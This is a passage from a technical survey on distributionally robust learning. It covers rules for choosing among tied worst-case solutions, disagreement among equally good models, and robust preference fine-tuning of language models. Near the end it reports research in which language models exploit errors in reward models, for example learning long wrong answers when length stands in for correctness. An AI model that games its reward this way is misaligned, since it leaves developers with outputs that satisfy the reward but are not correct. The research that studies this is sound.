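A modeller who knows which changes should not affect the right answer can restrict the uncertainty set to those changes. Dai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) assume in *Moderately Distributional Exploration for Domain Generalization* that an image arises from a semantic factor, which determines its label, and a non-semantic factor such as style. Their method, MODE, lets the adversary vary only the non-semantic factor.

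This assumption makes the solutions more likely to agree. If a model can recover the semantic factor from every image, and the factor's distribution does not change with style, then the lowest attainable risk is the same for every style. Adding styles to the uncertainty set can then remove solutions, including models that rely on style, but cannot add any.

In practice, MODE can only separate the factors approximately. One version applies a Fourier transform, which splits an image into amplitudes and phases, and treats the amplitudes as style. The other treats the mean and spread of a network's internal activations as style. Dai and colleagues tested both on PACS, which has photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and on Office-Home, which has 65 kinds. In each test, they trained on three image types and measured accuracy on the fourth.

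| Method | PACS, average accuracy | Office-Home, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 83.2% | 60.1% |
| MODE, Fourier version | 85.7% | 65.4% |
| MODE, activation version | 86.9% | 66.9% |
| Best earlier method in the comparison | 86.0% | 66.6% |

The gain over group DRO is clear, but the gain over the best earlier method is less than one point on each dataset. These figures measure accuracy, so they do not show whether separately trained models agreed more. Dai and colleagues also found that images lost their semantic content if the method changed their style too much. The lowest attainable risk then rises, and slack can return.

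Another method, RISe, uses a causal graph to specify which variables may shift. In *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021) ask a domain expert to name these variables, such as patients' ages, and limit the size of the shift with a divergence. They assume that the data include every common cause and that no other variable in the graph influences the ones that shift.

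In a simulation of sepsis treatment, where discharge from intensive care earns +1 and death −1, a policy's estimated worst-case value was −0.94 when all the transition probabilities could vary and −0.66 when only glucose levels could. A smaller uncertainty set at the same radius can't have a worse worst case, so this difference does not show which estimate is more accurate. A test on dosing the blood thinner warfarin is more informative because it compares estimates with actual results as the racial mix of patients changes. In that test, a method that let the whole joint distribution shift had a mean squared error of about 0.7, and RISe's error was lower.

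Singh and colleagues also give a case in which a causal predictor does badly. They fitted straight lines to data in which the outcome depended on the square of its cause. The predictor that used only the cause had a higher error than RISe, and its error grew as the population shifted. Even if the causal function is optimal, that does not help when the model class excludes it.

Venkatesh, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Credal Learning*, build the uncertainty set from whole data-generating processes. The modeller lists the possible environments, such as hospitals, and the possible labellers, such as doctors who interpret scans differently. Each pairing defines one coherent distribution, and the set contains all mixtures of these distributions. The worst case always occurs at a single pairing, so the modeller doesn't need a radius but does need complete lists of environments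 and labellers.

They measure the size of the set by the greatest total variation distance between any two of its members. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. With one environment and definite labels, the size equals the highest rate of disagreement between two labellers. With several environments, a modest change in the inputs can increase the size sharply if the labellers disagree about the new inputs.

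For a loss between 0 and 1, a model's risks on two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance between those distributions. Each model's risk therefore varies little across a small uncertainty set, so models with the same worst-case risk have similar risk profiles. They may still make their mistakes on different inputs.

A large set of coherent processes can still leave several solutions tied. In the three-group example, let one environment contain only the input (1, 0) and the other only (0, 1). Two labellers give the same noisy targets in the first environment, but in the second, one gives 1 and the other gives −1. Pairing each environment with each labeller produces exactly groups A, B and C, so every $\theta_2$ from −1 to 1 is still optimal.

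## How can one solution be chosen from the tied set?

When several models share the lowest worst-case risk, the modeller can choose one by adding a further criterion, called a selection rule. The three-group example is a good test of such rules because all its tied models, with $\theta_1 = 0$ and $\theta_2$ between −1 and 1, are admissible. Removing dominated models therefore eliminates none of them, and capping the adversary's weights can give only a weak preference for $\theta_2 = 0$.

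### Four rules applied to the example

One rule is to choose the tied model with the lowest weighted average of the group risks. As in the earlier calculation, $\theta_2$ is then 0 if groups B and C have equal weights, and 1/3 if B counts twice as much as C. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2021), a paper on worst-group fairness, mentions an earlier method that broke ties by overall accuracy, which weights each group by its share of the data. Under such a rule, collecting twice as many examples from B as from C, rather than equal numbers, would move the prediction at (0, 1) from 0 to 1/3, even if the groups themselves had not changed.

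Diana and colleagues propose the *lexicographic* rule instead. It minimises the highest group risk, then the second-highest risk among the models that remain, and so on. For the tied models in the example, the second-highest risk is $(1 + |\theta_2|)^2$, so the rule returns $\theta_2 = 0$, with risks of 4, 1 and 1. The result is always admissible, because if another model dominated it, that model's risks, sorted from highest to lowest, would be no higher in any position and lower in at least one, so the rule would have chosen that model.

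A third rule picks the tied model with the shortest parameter vector, which is again (0, 0). However, this choice depends on the parameterisation. Replacing $\theta_2$ with $\phi + 0.5$ leaves the model class unchanged, but the shortest vector $(\theta_1, \phi)$ now gives a prediction of 0.5 at (0, 1).

*Minimax regret* subtracts the best attainable risk on each group before taking the maximum. These best risks are 4, 0 and 0, so the largest regret is

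$$\max\{\,\theta_1^2,\; (1 + |\theta_2|)^2\,\}.$$

Its lowest value is 1, which requires $\theta_2 = 0$ but allows any $\theta_1$ from −1 to 1. Minimising regret therefore also produces a tie, and most of the new solutions are not worst-case minimisers. For example, (1, 0) has a risk of 5 on group A. Only (0, 0) minimises both worst-case risk and regret, and it dominates all the other regret minimisers. To use regret as a tie-breaker, a modeller should therefore minimise it only among the worst-case minimisers, which gives (0, 0).

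All these rules except the average with unequal weights predict 0 at (0, 1), because B and C are mirror images. The rules differ more when the modeller drops group C.

| Rule | Solution with groups A, B and C | Solution with groups A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average among tied models | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Lexicographic | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Shortest parameter vector among tied models | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
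| Minimax regret over all models | $\theta_2 = 0$, $\theta_1$ from −1 to 1 | (0, 1) |

With only groups A and B, the model (0, 1) has the lowest attainable risk on both. The shortest-vector rule instead returns a dominated model with a risk of 1 on group B.

### Regret and unequal noise

A group's raw risk includes noise that no model can remove. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows how this noise can distort the robust objective. In its example, the outcome is always 0.1 under one distribution and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the other. The learner must predict either 0.3 or 0.6 and is scored by squared loss.

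| Prediction | Risk, constant outcome | Risk, random outcome | Highest risk | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

The random outcome has a variance of 0.25, so any prediction has a risk of at least 0.25 on it. Distributionally robust optimisation gives a prediction of 0.6, which raises the risk on the constant outcome by 0.21 to lower the risk on the random one by 0.03. Minimax regret gives 0.3.

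The lexicographic rule also compares raw risks. If group C in the three-group example had noise of variance 1, its risk would be $(\theta_2 + 1)^2 + 1$, and the lexicographic solution would move to $\theta_2 = -0.25$. Equal-weight averaging and minimax regret would still give $\theta_2 = 0$.

Regret can also lead to a worse choice. Agarwal and Zhang describe a case much like the following, with two distributions and three models.

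| Model | Risk on first distribution | Risk on second distribution | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| $f_2$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| $f_3$ | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

Minimax regret selects $f_2$, whereas the ordinary robust objective selects $f_3$. Compared with $f_2$, $f_3$ is 0.01 worse on the first distribution and 0.50 better on the second. Agarwal and Zhang consider $f_3$ arguably the right choice. The problem with minimax regret here is that it compares each model with $f_1$ on the first distribution, where no acceptable model comes close to $f_1$.

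Their guarantees assume a bounded loss that varies smoothly with the prediction, a finite set of distributions, and a limit $B$ on how much any distribution can increase the weight of an example. With $n$ training examples, the worst-case regret of the trained model exceeds the lowest attainable value by at most a multiple of $B/\sqrt{n}$. For squared loss and a convex model class, the excess shrinks like $B/n$ if some model has almost no regret on any distribution. The worst-case raw risk can converge more slowly, because raw losses vary more between samples than differences in loss do.

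Agarwal and Zhang compute the solution by repeatedly training a model on a weighted mixture of the distributions and then increasing the weights of those with high regret. The result is a random mixture of all the trained models. Their analysis uses about $n^2$ rounds for $n$ training examples to match the faster statistical rate. For the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds, that would mean about 23 million complete training runs. The method also needs a separate run for each distribution to estimate the lowest risk attainable on it.

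If a large network can fit every training example, the best attainable training risk is zero for every group. Regret on the training data then equals risk, so minimising the largest regret is the same as group DRO. The modeller would need regularisation or held-out data to measure how much noise each group has.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation needed. *Efficient Stochastic Approximation of Minimax Excess Risk Optimization* (2023) concerns stochastic methods for the same objective, with regret called "excess risk". *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) applies the idea to groups whose records contain different tests. Additional tests can't raise a group's best attainable loss if the model is free to ignore them, so two such groups with equal raw losses may be at very different distances from their best attainable losses.

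*Learning Against Nature* (2026) gives an economic argument for regret. It studies someone who interprets a signal without knowing the process that produced it. In this setting, maximising the lowest utility leads to a trivial rule. Regret compares the person's belief with the one they would have held had they known the process, so it penalises ignoring data that could have been informative.

### Computing the lexicographic solution

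A limit on the second-highest risk is awkward to optimise under, because a mixture of two models that meet the limit can exceed it. Suppose one classifier has error rates of 0.5 and 0 on two groups, and another has 0 and 0.5. The second-highest error is 0 for each, but choosing between them with equal probability gives 0.25 on both groups. Diana and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting sums of risks instead. They minimise the highest group risk, then the largest sum of any two group risks, then the largest sum of any three, keeping the earlier limits at each stage. These limits are convex when the loss is convex, and the exact solutions are the same as before. In the three-group example, the successive values are 4, 5 and 6.

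Each stage is a game in which a learner fits a model to weighted groups and an auditor penalises the most violated limit. The number of limits grows exponentially with the number of groups, but the auditor can find the most violated one by sorting the group risks. Diana and colleagues prove that the algorithm is efficient for convex losses and a convex, compact model class. For classification, it returns a random mixture of classifiers and needs a routine that solves ordinary weighted training problems.

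Small errors at one stage can change the next because the result of each stage determines which models are allowed in the one after it. In an example adapted from Diana and colleagues, the learner may use either of two classifiers or any random mixture of them.

| Model | Error on group 1 | Error on group 2 | Error on group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| $h_2$ | 0.502 | 0 | 0.500 |
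| Equal mixture | 0.501 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The exact rule returns $h_1$, the only model with a worst-group error of 0.500. If the first stage overestimates this value by 0.001, the equal mixture also becomes eligible. The second stage then selects the mixture because it halves the second-highest error, although the error on group 3 rises from 0 to 0.25. Diana and colleagues therefore define an approximate solution as one that meets the requirements for *some* sequence of small tolerances. With enough examples from each group, a solution that satisfies this definition on the training sample also satisfies it on the true distribution, with high probability. Both $h_1$ and the mixture qualify at a tolerance of 0.001, so two approximate solutions can have very different errors on group 3.

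Abernethy, Schapire and Syed (2024), in *Lexicographic Optimization*, study when such errors disappear. They call a set of attainable outcomes *stable* if the stage-by-stage method approaches the exact lexicographic solution as the tolerance shrinks. Every convex polytope, a set with finitely many corners and flat faces, is stable. The mixtures in the table form a line segment, which is a convex polytope, so a tolerance far below 0.001 recovers nearly the exact solution.

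Curved convex sets can be unstable. Rewritten in terms of risks, one of their examples has $r_1$ between 1 and 2, $r_2$ and $r_3$ between 0 and 1, and the constraint

$$(r_1 - 1)\,r_3 \ge (1 - r_2)^2.$$

The exact solution is (1, 1, 0). Suppose the first stage stops at $r_1 = 1 + \varepsilon^2$. The second stage could then lower $r_2$ to $1 - \varepsilon$, but it may stop at $1 - \varepsilon/2$, which is within a tolerance of $\varepsilon$. The constraint then requires $r_3 \ge 1/4$. Both errors vanish as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, but their ratio in the constraint stays the same, so $r_3$ does not approach zero.

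The three-group example is better behaved. With a tolerance of 0.01 at each stage, $\theta_2$ stays within 0.005 of zero, because the second-stage objective depends directly on the groups that do not affect the worst-case objective.

A single objective can replace the stages. For a large constant $c$, the modeller minimises

$$\sum_g \exp(c\, r_g(\theta)),$$

where the highest risks contribute most. Abernethy and colleagues prove that the minimisers approach the lexicographic solution as $c$ grows if the set of outcomes is stable. The two highest risks exceed their lexicographic values by at most about $(\log m)/c$ for $m$ groups, but the others can converge arbitrarily slowly. In the three-group example, every positive $c$ gives (0, 0).

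The exponential objective converges slowly to the lexicographic rule as $c$ grows, which may be an advantage. Suppose one model has risks of 0.999, 0.999 and 0 on three groups, and another has 1, 1/3 and 1/3. The lexicographic rule selects the first because its highest risk is 0.001 lower, even though its second-highest risk is about three times that of the other model. The exponential objective favours the second model unless $c$ exceeds about 690.

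Abernethy and colleagues also analyse an algorithm that weights each group by an exponential function of $c$ times its average risk so far. This algorithm minimises the exponential objective when the learner mixes finitely many candidates and responds optimally at each step. The group DRO algorithm instead repeatedly multiplies the weights by a factor that depends on the latest loss, which is why it could stop at either 0.66 or −0.66 in the three-group example.

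### Does a unique solution make training runs agree?

Abernethy and colleagues prove that exactly one risk profile is lexicographically optimal if the set of attainable profiles is non-empty, convex and compact. Several models may share that profile. The classifiers J, K and L each had a 20% error rate in both groups, but they gave conflicting answers on half the inputs. Weighted averages, lexicographic comparisons and regret depend only on group risks, so they cannot distinguish the three classifiers.

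A rule that selects a single model helps only if training can find that model. For example, adding $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the worst-case risk makes (0, 0) the only solution of the three-group problem for every positive $\lambda$. But with $\lambda = 0.01$, the regularised objective is only 0.01 higher for the models that predict 1 and −1 at (0, 1). A training run that stops within 0.01 of the minimum could return either of them.

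Some training methods impose such a penalty indirectly. For linear least squares, *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues, 2026) shows that adding Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ to the inputs adds $\sigma^2$ times the squared length of the coefficient vector to the average loss. A small Wasserstein ball adds a penalty proportional to the vector's length times the average absolute error. Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of examples, leaves the least-squares solution unchanged. The paper also gives counterexamples with other losses and models, where Mixup changes the solution, so a modeller cannot assume that a technique breaks ties the same way in a neural network as in linear least squares.

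Even a precise stopping rule may guarantee only the value. Aradillas Fernández, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems*, consider random choices among $I$ decision rules with risks between 0 and $M$. Their algorithm comes within $\epsilon$ of the lowest worst-case risk after

$$T = \left\lceil \frac{2M^2 \ln I}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

steps. For ten rules, $M = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, that is 46,052 steps. The same bound holds if the modeller replaces risk with regret. The bound does not determine which near-minimiser the algorithm returns, but the algorithm itself is reproducible because it fixes the starting weights and step size. Neural-network training usually lacks that property. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) points out that two models trained on the same data can disagree if the model class is non-convex and the training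 is random.

It is also easy to make runs agree without improving the model. Two teams that use the same data, code, hardware and random seed can get identical networks, although a different seed might have reversed some of the answers. A principled rule can make every run agree on an answer that is never correct. In the three-group example, the equal-weight, lexicographic and shortest-vector rules all predict 0 at (0, 1), where the target is always 1 or −1, so the squared error is 1 on every example from B and C. Predicting 0 is a sensible compromise if the modeller doesn't know which group will appear, but it doesn't indicate which target is right.

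### Averaging and abstaining

The modeller can combine several tied models instead of selecting one. For squared loss, averaging their predictions cannot raise the worst-case risk. Suppose random initialisation makes $\theta_2$ equal to 0.7 or −0.7 with equal probability. Two averages, each of $M$ independently trained models, then typically differ by about $0.99/\sqrt{M}$, which is 0.31 for ten models and 0.10 for a hundred. Increasing $M$ does not reduce the disagreement between individual models.

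Voting has no such guarantee for classification errors. A majority vote among J, K and L happens to make no errors in the first group and one in the second, while each classifier alone makes one in each group. But three classifiers that are each wrong on 40% of inputs can produce a vote that is wrong on 60%, if exactly two of them are wrong on each of those inputs.

A system can also abstain and pass the case to a person when its models disagree. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, tested this idea on medical images, including X-rays, blood cells and breast ultrasounds. They trained 1,500 networks in sets of 50 that differed only in the initial weights of the final layer. In their main experiments, only two networks were statistically distinguishable from the best in their set. The share of images whose diagnosis depended on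 the choice of network ranged from 1.2% to 50%.

Some of these networks may still have differed in quality. In one set, accuracy varied by up to 16%, and with limited test data, real differences may not be statistically significant. Validation accuracy was also a poor guide to test accuracy, so choosing the network with the best validation score did not solve the problem.

Abstaining improved accuracy and stability on the remaining cases, but it could not exclude images that all the networks misclassified in the same way. More accurate networks disagreed less. On retinal scans, a larger architecture raised average accuracy from 86.7% to 91.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 9.9 percentage points. On X-rays, where the larger architecture did not improve accuracy, agreement hardly changed.

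According to *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, disagreement among good models may show that an input is difficult. One measure of disagreement is the share of model pairs that give different answers. For J, K and L, this share is 2/3 on input 1, where the majority is right, and also 2/3 on input 6, where the majority is wrong. Disagreement can also come from slack. With only groups A and B, the input (0, 1) is easy because its target is always 1, but the tied models' predictions for it range from −1 to 3.

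Abstaining when J, K and L disagree also changes the robust problem. They are unanimous on two of the five inputs in the first group and three of the five in the second, so people in the first group would wait for human review more often. A worst-case objective for such a system must penalise abstention, since otherwise the best policy is never to answer.

### New labels for disputed inputs

If two binary classifiers have equal error rates on a distribution, labelling the inputs from that distribution on which they disagree cannot help the modeller choose between them. Exactly one classifier is right on each disputed input, so equal error rates mean that each is right on half of these inputs. For example, J and L disagree on inputs 1, 3, 6 and 7, and each is right on two of them. The modeller needs labels from a distribution on which the models' risks differ, such as photographs of waterbirds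 on land.

New labels may also have no effect if the modeller adds them to the robust objective. Suppose a new group in the three-group example has input (0, 1) and target 0.5. Its risk is at most 2.25 for every tied model, below the worst-case risk of 4, so every tied model remains optimal. Choosing the tied model with the lowest risk on the new group would instead give $\theta_2 = 0.5$.

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) uses existing validation labels to edit the models' predictions. Its *pairwise reconciliation* method finds the two models that disagree most and collects the validation examples on which one gives a clearly higher score than the other. The labels show which model does worse on those examples. The method shifts that model's scores towards the labels and the average of all the models, and keeps the change only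 if it reduces the squared error. It then applies the same shift to test inputs where the pair disagrees in the same direction.

A second method, *local patching*, corrects each model separately if it consistently predicts too high or too low on similar validation examples. Haghighat and colleagues tested both methods on four datasets, with 25 models per dataset and ten random seeds. The table shows changes in accuracy relative to averaging the original models' scores, and changes in how often two models' scores differ by more than 0.05.

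| Dataset | Accuracy, reconciliation | Disagreement, reconciliation | Accuracy, patching | Disagreement, patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | +0.28% | −99.67% | −0.49% | −39.95% |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | −0.73% | −99.77% | −1.82% | −18.93% |
| Folk Mobility | +0.99% | −90.53% | −0.80% | −20.82% |
| Folk Travel | +2.58% | −96.06% | −4.19% | −21.86% |

Reconciliation nearly eliminated disagreement between the models, with little loss of accuracy. It cannot correct a mistake that all the models share, because it acts only where they differ. Patching was meant to correct such mistakes, and it reduced the average gap between predictions and the labels of nearby validation examples by 6% to 14%. But extreme scores do better on this measure. If 70% of nearby labels are positive, a score of 0.7 has an average absolute error of 0.42, while a score of 1 has an error of 0.30. Majority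 voting, which corrects no bias, reduced the measure by 8% to 29%.

These experiments measured average performance, so they do not show what happened to the worst group. A third method in the same paper is riskier for that group because it flips training labels that strongly contradict the models' average prediction. If the models all rely on the background of a bird photograph, those labels may be the correct ones for waterbirds on land, and flipping them would remove the evidence that group DRO needs.

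### Reasons to keep the models different

Eliminating disagreement among good models also removes alternatives that their owner could use. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, study what happens when an attacker finds small changes to the input that mislead the deployed model. If other near-minimisers rely on different features, the owner can switch to one that the attack does not affect, without retraining. Variety can also help people who face many decisions. For example, if every lender used the same model, an applicant whom it wrongly rejected would be rejected by all of them.

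Classifiers in the set also stay close to the lowest error rate under small shifts. If the new distribution is within total variation distance $\delta$ of the old one, a classifier whose error rate was within $\tau$ of the lowest before the shift is within $\tau + 2\delta$ of the lowest afterwards.

The main drawback that Hsu and colleagues identify is a loss of privacy. A single decision tree with few branches reveals little about its training data, but each additional tree gives an attacker more information about the same records. On the COMPAS data, more diverse collections of trees stayed more accurate under attack, but they also let the training data be reconstructed more accurately. An owner can limit the leak by keeping the alternatives secret until they are needed, though each replacement put into use reveals more.

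## What follows for language models and reinforcement-learning agents?

After pre-training a language model on text, developers adjust it using human preferences or answers that a program can check. They can use a worst-case objective at this stage in several ways. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) describe two earlier methods that protect groups of users in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*. Ramesh and colleagues (2024) keep a separate preference dataset for each group and train against the worst weighting of the group losses. Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) learn a reward function for each sub-population and maximise the lowest reward. Xu and colleagues assume no groups and put a Wasserstein or Kullback–Leibler (KL) ball around a single dataset.

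The groups can also be subjects, as in *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, which trains a small student model to imitate three teachers, one each for mathematics, code and following instructions. The loss in each subject is the divergence between the student's predictions and the teacher's, estimated from a few responses at each step. Under standard group DRO, the worst subject changed 52 times in 145 steps, and the gap between the two worst subjects was often smaller than one standard deviation of the noise. A spike in the code loss raised its weight from 0.30 to 0.56, and the weight stayed high after code was no longer the worst subject.

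These failures come from imperfect optimisation and can occur without a tie. Even if the worst-case problem had a single solution, noise could lead two runs to different weights and different models. The paper's remedy limits the effect of spikes and recalculates the weights from recent data. It also defines the worst subject as the one that has fallen furthest below its own best level. Like regret, this avoids comparing raw losses.

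### What pairwise preferences leave undetermined

Preference data usually consist of comparisons. A person sees two answers, $a_1$ and $a_2$, to a prompt $x$ and picks the better one. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each answer has a reward $r(x, a)$ and that

$$P(a_1 \succ a_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, a_1)}}{e^{r(x, a_1)} + e^{r(x, a_2)}}.$$

Adding the same number $c(x)$ to the reward of every answer to a prompt multiplies the numerator and denominator of the win probability by $e^{c(x)}$, which leaves it unchanged. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 give the first answer a 73% chance of winning, and so do rewards of 102 and 101, so no amount of comparison data can distinguish these reward functions.

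This tie is exact but usually harmless. Standard fine-tuning looks for a policy, here the model's probabilities of giving each answer, that earns a high reward without moving far from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The solution is

$$\pi^*(a \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid x)\, e^{r(x,a)/\beta},$$

where $\beta$ sets the cost of moving and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Adding $c(x)$ to the rewards multiplies $Z(x)$ and the exponential by the same factor, so the policy does not change.

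The choice of $c(x)$ does matter if an objective compares rewards between groups. Suppose a developer learns one reward function per group from comparisons and then maximises the lowest average reward. Subtracting 100 from every reward in one group's function leaves its fit to the data unchanged, but that group will probably look the worst off under every policy. Training would then maximise only that group's reward. Objectives like this need a common zero point, such as the average reward of the reference model's answers.

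### A robust preference method step by step

Sahu and Wells (2025), in *DRO-REBEL*, use only differences in reward, so $c(x)$ cancels. They add a worst case to REBEL, an algorithm that Gao and colleagues introduced in 2024. Each step starts from the current policy $\pi_t$ and a fixed reward function. Let $s_\theta(a) = \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x) - \log \pi_t(a \mid x)$ be the change in an answer's log-probability. For an example $z$, which contains a prompt, two answers and a label for the preferred one, the loss is

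$$\ell(\theta; z) = \left(\frac{s_\theta(a_1) - s_\theta(a_2)}{\eta} - \big[r(x,a_1) - r(x,a_2)\big]\right)^2.$$

The difference $s_\theta(a_1) - s_\theta(a_2)$ measures how far the new policy has shifted from $a_2$ towards $a_1$. The loss is zero when this shift equals $\eta$ times the difference in reward. For example, if $\eta = 0.5$ and the rewards are 2 for $a_1$ and 1 for $a_2$, the odds of $a_1$ against $a_2$ should rise by a factor of $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65.

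The uncertainty set contains every distribution of $z$ within a radius $\varepsilon$ of the one that generated the data. Sahu and Wells measure this radius with a Wasserstein distance, the KL divergence or the $\chi^2$ divergence (the Pearson divergence described earlier). The robust step minimises the highest expected loss over this set. In practice, the Wasserstein version penalises how sharply the loss changes with the example, and the KL version uses the exponential tilting described earlier. The $\chi^2$ version finds a threshold and gives weight only to examples with losses above it.

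The theorems assume that the reward is a linear function of known features and that the policy is *log-linear*, meaning that $\pi_\theta(a \mid x)$ is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \psi(x,a))$ for a known list of features $\psi$. They also need *data coverage*. Writing $\Delta\psi = \psi(x,a_1) - \psi(x,a_2)$, this requires some $\lambda > 0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_Q[\Delta\psi\,\Delta\psi^\top] \succeq \lambda I \quad \text{for every } Q \in \mathcal{Q}.$$

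The two answers must differ by at least a minimum amount in every direction of feature space, under every distribution in the set.

The last two assumptions make the solution unique. With a log-linear policy, the normalising constants cancel and the loss becomes that of a linear regression,

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{\eta}(\theta - \theta_t)^\top \Delta\psi - \Delta r\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward. The matrix of second derivatives of its expectation is $\tfrac{2}{\eta^2}\mathbb{E}_Q[\Delta\psi\,\Delta\psi^\top]$, so coverage makes the risk strongly convex with constant $2\lambda/\eta^2$ under every $Q$. The maximum of such functions is strongly convex with the same constant, and there is only one worst-case minimiser. The linear reward plays no part in this argument. It helps to bound the loss, which the theorems need to control sampling error.

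### What happens without coverage

Suppose the two features record whether an answer is correct and whether it is long. In every training comparison, one answer is correct and long and the other is wrong and short, so $\Delta\psi = (1, 1)$. If training starts from $\theta_t = (0,0)$ with $\eta = 1$ and a reward difference of 1, the loss is $(\theta_1 + \theta_2 - 1)^2$, which is zero for every policy with $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 1$.

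| $\theta$ | Chance of choosing correct and long over wrong and short | Chance of choosing correct and short over wrong and long |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| (0, 1) | 73% | 27% |
| (2, −1) | 73% | 95% |

These policies score the same under any reweighting of the comparisons, so optimising over a KL or $\chi^2$ ball cannot distinguish between them. But they behave differently when choosing between a short correct answer and a long wrong one.

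Coverage can also fail harmlessly. A feature that depends only on the prompt has the same value for both answers, so the data do not determine its coefficient. Changing that coefficient does not change the policy, just as adding $c(x)$ to the reward does not.

A larger uncertainty set makes coverage harder to satisfy. If one response is more correct and the other is longer in 5% of the comparisons, the data cover both directions. But a KL ball of radius 0.052 contains a distribution that omits those comparisons, because its KL divergence from the data distribution is only $-\log 0.95 \approx 0.051$. The uniqueness theorem then no longer applies, although the solution may still be unique.

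Even with coverage, the guaranteed curvature may be too small to be useful. Sahu and Wells assume that the feature vectors have length at most 1, so the eigenvalues of $\mathbb{E}_Q[\Delta\psi\,\Delta\psi^\top]$ sum to at most 4. With 4,000 features, the smallest eigenvalue is at most 0.001, and for $\eta = 1$ the guaranteed convexity constant is at most 0.002. By the earlier distance bound, a run that stops within 0.001 of the minimum value could still be at a distance of 1 from the solution. Imperfect optimisation could therefore make the runs end at different points even without an exact tie.

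Xu and colleagues make the same assumptions about the policy and coverage for their robust versions of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. Their convexity constant also depends on the slope of the Bradley–Terry curve, and is only about $0.018\lambda$ when $\beta = 1$ and the parameter vector has length at most 1.

Both papers say their analysis extends to neural networks under smoothness assumptions. Smoothness alone cannot make the parameters unique, because swapping hidden units changes the parameters without changing the function the network computes. A uniqueness result for neural policies would have to be about the functions they compute, and would need some replacement for coverage.

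### What the robust methods achieved

Sahu and Wells prove that the distance between the solution estimated from $n$ comparisons and the population solution shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$. Halving this guaranteed error takes 16 times as much data. They obtain the faster rate of $n^{-1/2}$ when the radius shrinks like $1/n$ for Wasserstein sets or $1/n^2$ for KL and $\chi^2$ sets. But sets that small may exclude the true distribution, in which case the robustness guarantee no longer holds. In a simulation with 15 preference groups, the error fell at close to the slower rate when the radii were large enough for the sets to contain the true proportions with a stated probability.

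They also fine-tuned two Llama models on pairs of answers that a reward model had scored, then tested them on HH-RLHF, a different dataset that contains human comparisons. The table shows the share of these comparisons in which the preferred answer gained probability relative to the rejected one, measured against the reference model.

| Method | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
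|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| DPO with a KL ball | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| REBEL with a $\chi^2$ ball | 77.3% | 78.0% |

On the smaller model, replacing DPO with REBEL added 1.7 points and the $\chi^2$ ball added another 3.5. The reported margins of error are between 1.1 and 1.6 points. This measure uses existing answers, so it doesn't show whether the model writes better answers or whether separately trained models agree.

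Results on general benchmarks were more mixed. When Xu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a KL ball instead of ordinary DPO, its score on the MATH benchmark rose from 3% to 24% in one setting, but its score on MUSR, a test of multi-step reasoning, fell from 44% to 34%.

### Reward models that agree on test data

A reward model, like a policy, can learn to favour length rather than correctness. If the correct answer is always the longer one in the comparisons, a model that rewards length and one that rewards correctness will rank each pair the same way on any test set from the same source. Fine-tuning for high reward may then produce long wrong answers, which the two models score differently. Unlike the choice of $c(x)$, the choice between these reward models changes what the language model learns to write.

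In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that reward models that performed similarly on ordinary test data gave very different rewards when used to align a language model. Combining several reward models reduced how much the language model exploited their errors, especially when the reward models came from different pre-training runs. Some exploitation remained because the reward models shared some errors. Their measured performance was similar, so they were near-minimisers but not necessarily exactly tied.

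### An exact tie on unseen formats

When a program can check an answer, developers can replace the reward model with a rule. Such rules often require the answer in a particular format, such as inside a box. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Generalization Robustness of Multimodal RLVR*, study models that answer questions about images and learn from rewards of this kind. They prove that training cannot distinguish between certain policies under the following assumptions:

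- Training uses only some of the templates that could express a question.
- An unseen template $B$ requires a format that is incompatible with all the training formats.
- The model class contains two policies that behave identically on every template except $B$, and both answer correctly in the requested format during training. On $B$, both give the correct answer, but $\pi_1$ uses an old format and $\pi_2$ uses the requested one.
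- A correct answer in the requested format earns $R_{\max}$, and any answer in an incompatible format earns $R_{\min}$.

Both policies earn the maximum reward in training. If a share $m_B$ of test prompts uses template $B$, their expected test rewards differ by at least

$$m_B\,(R_{\max} - R_{\min}).$$

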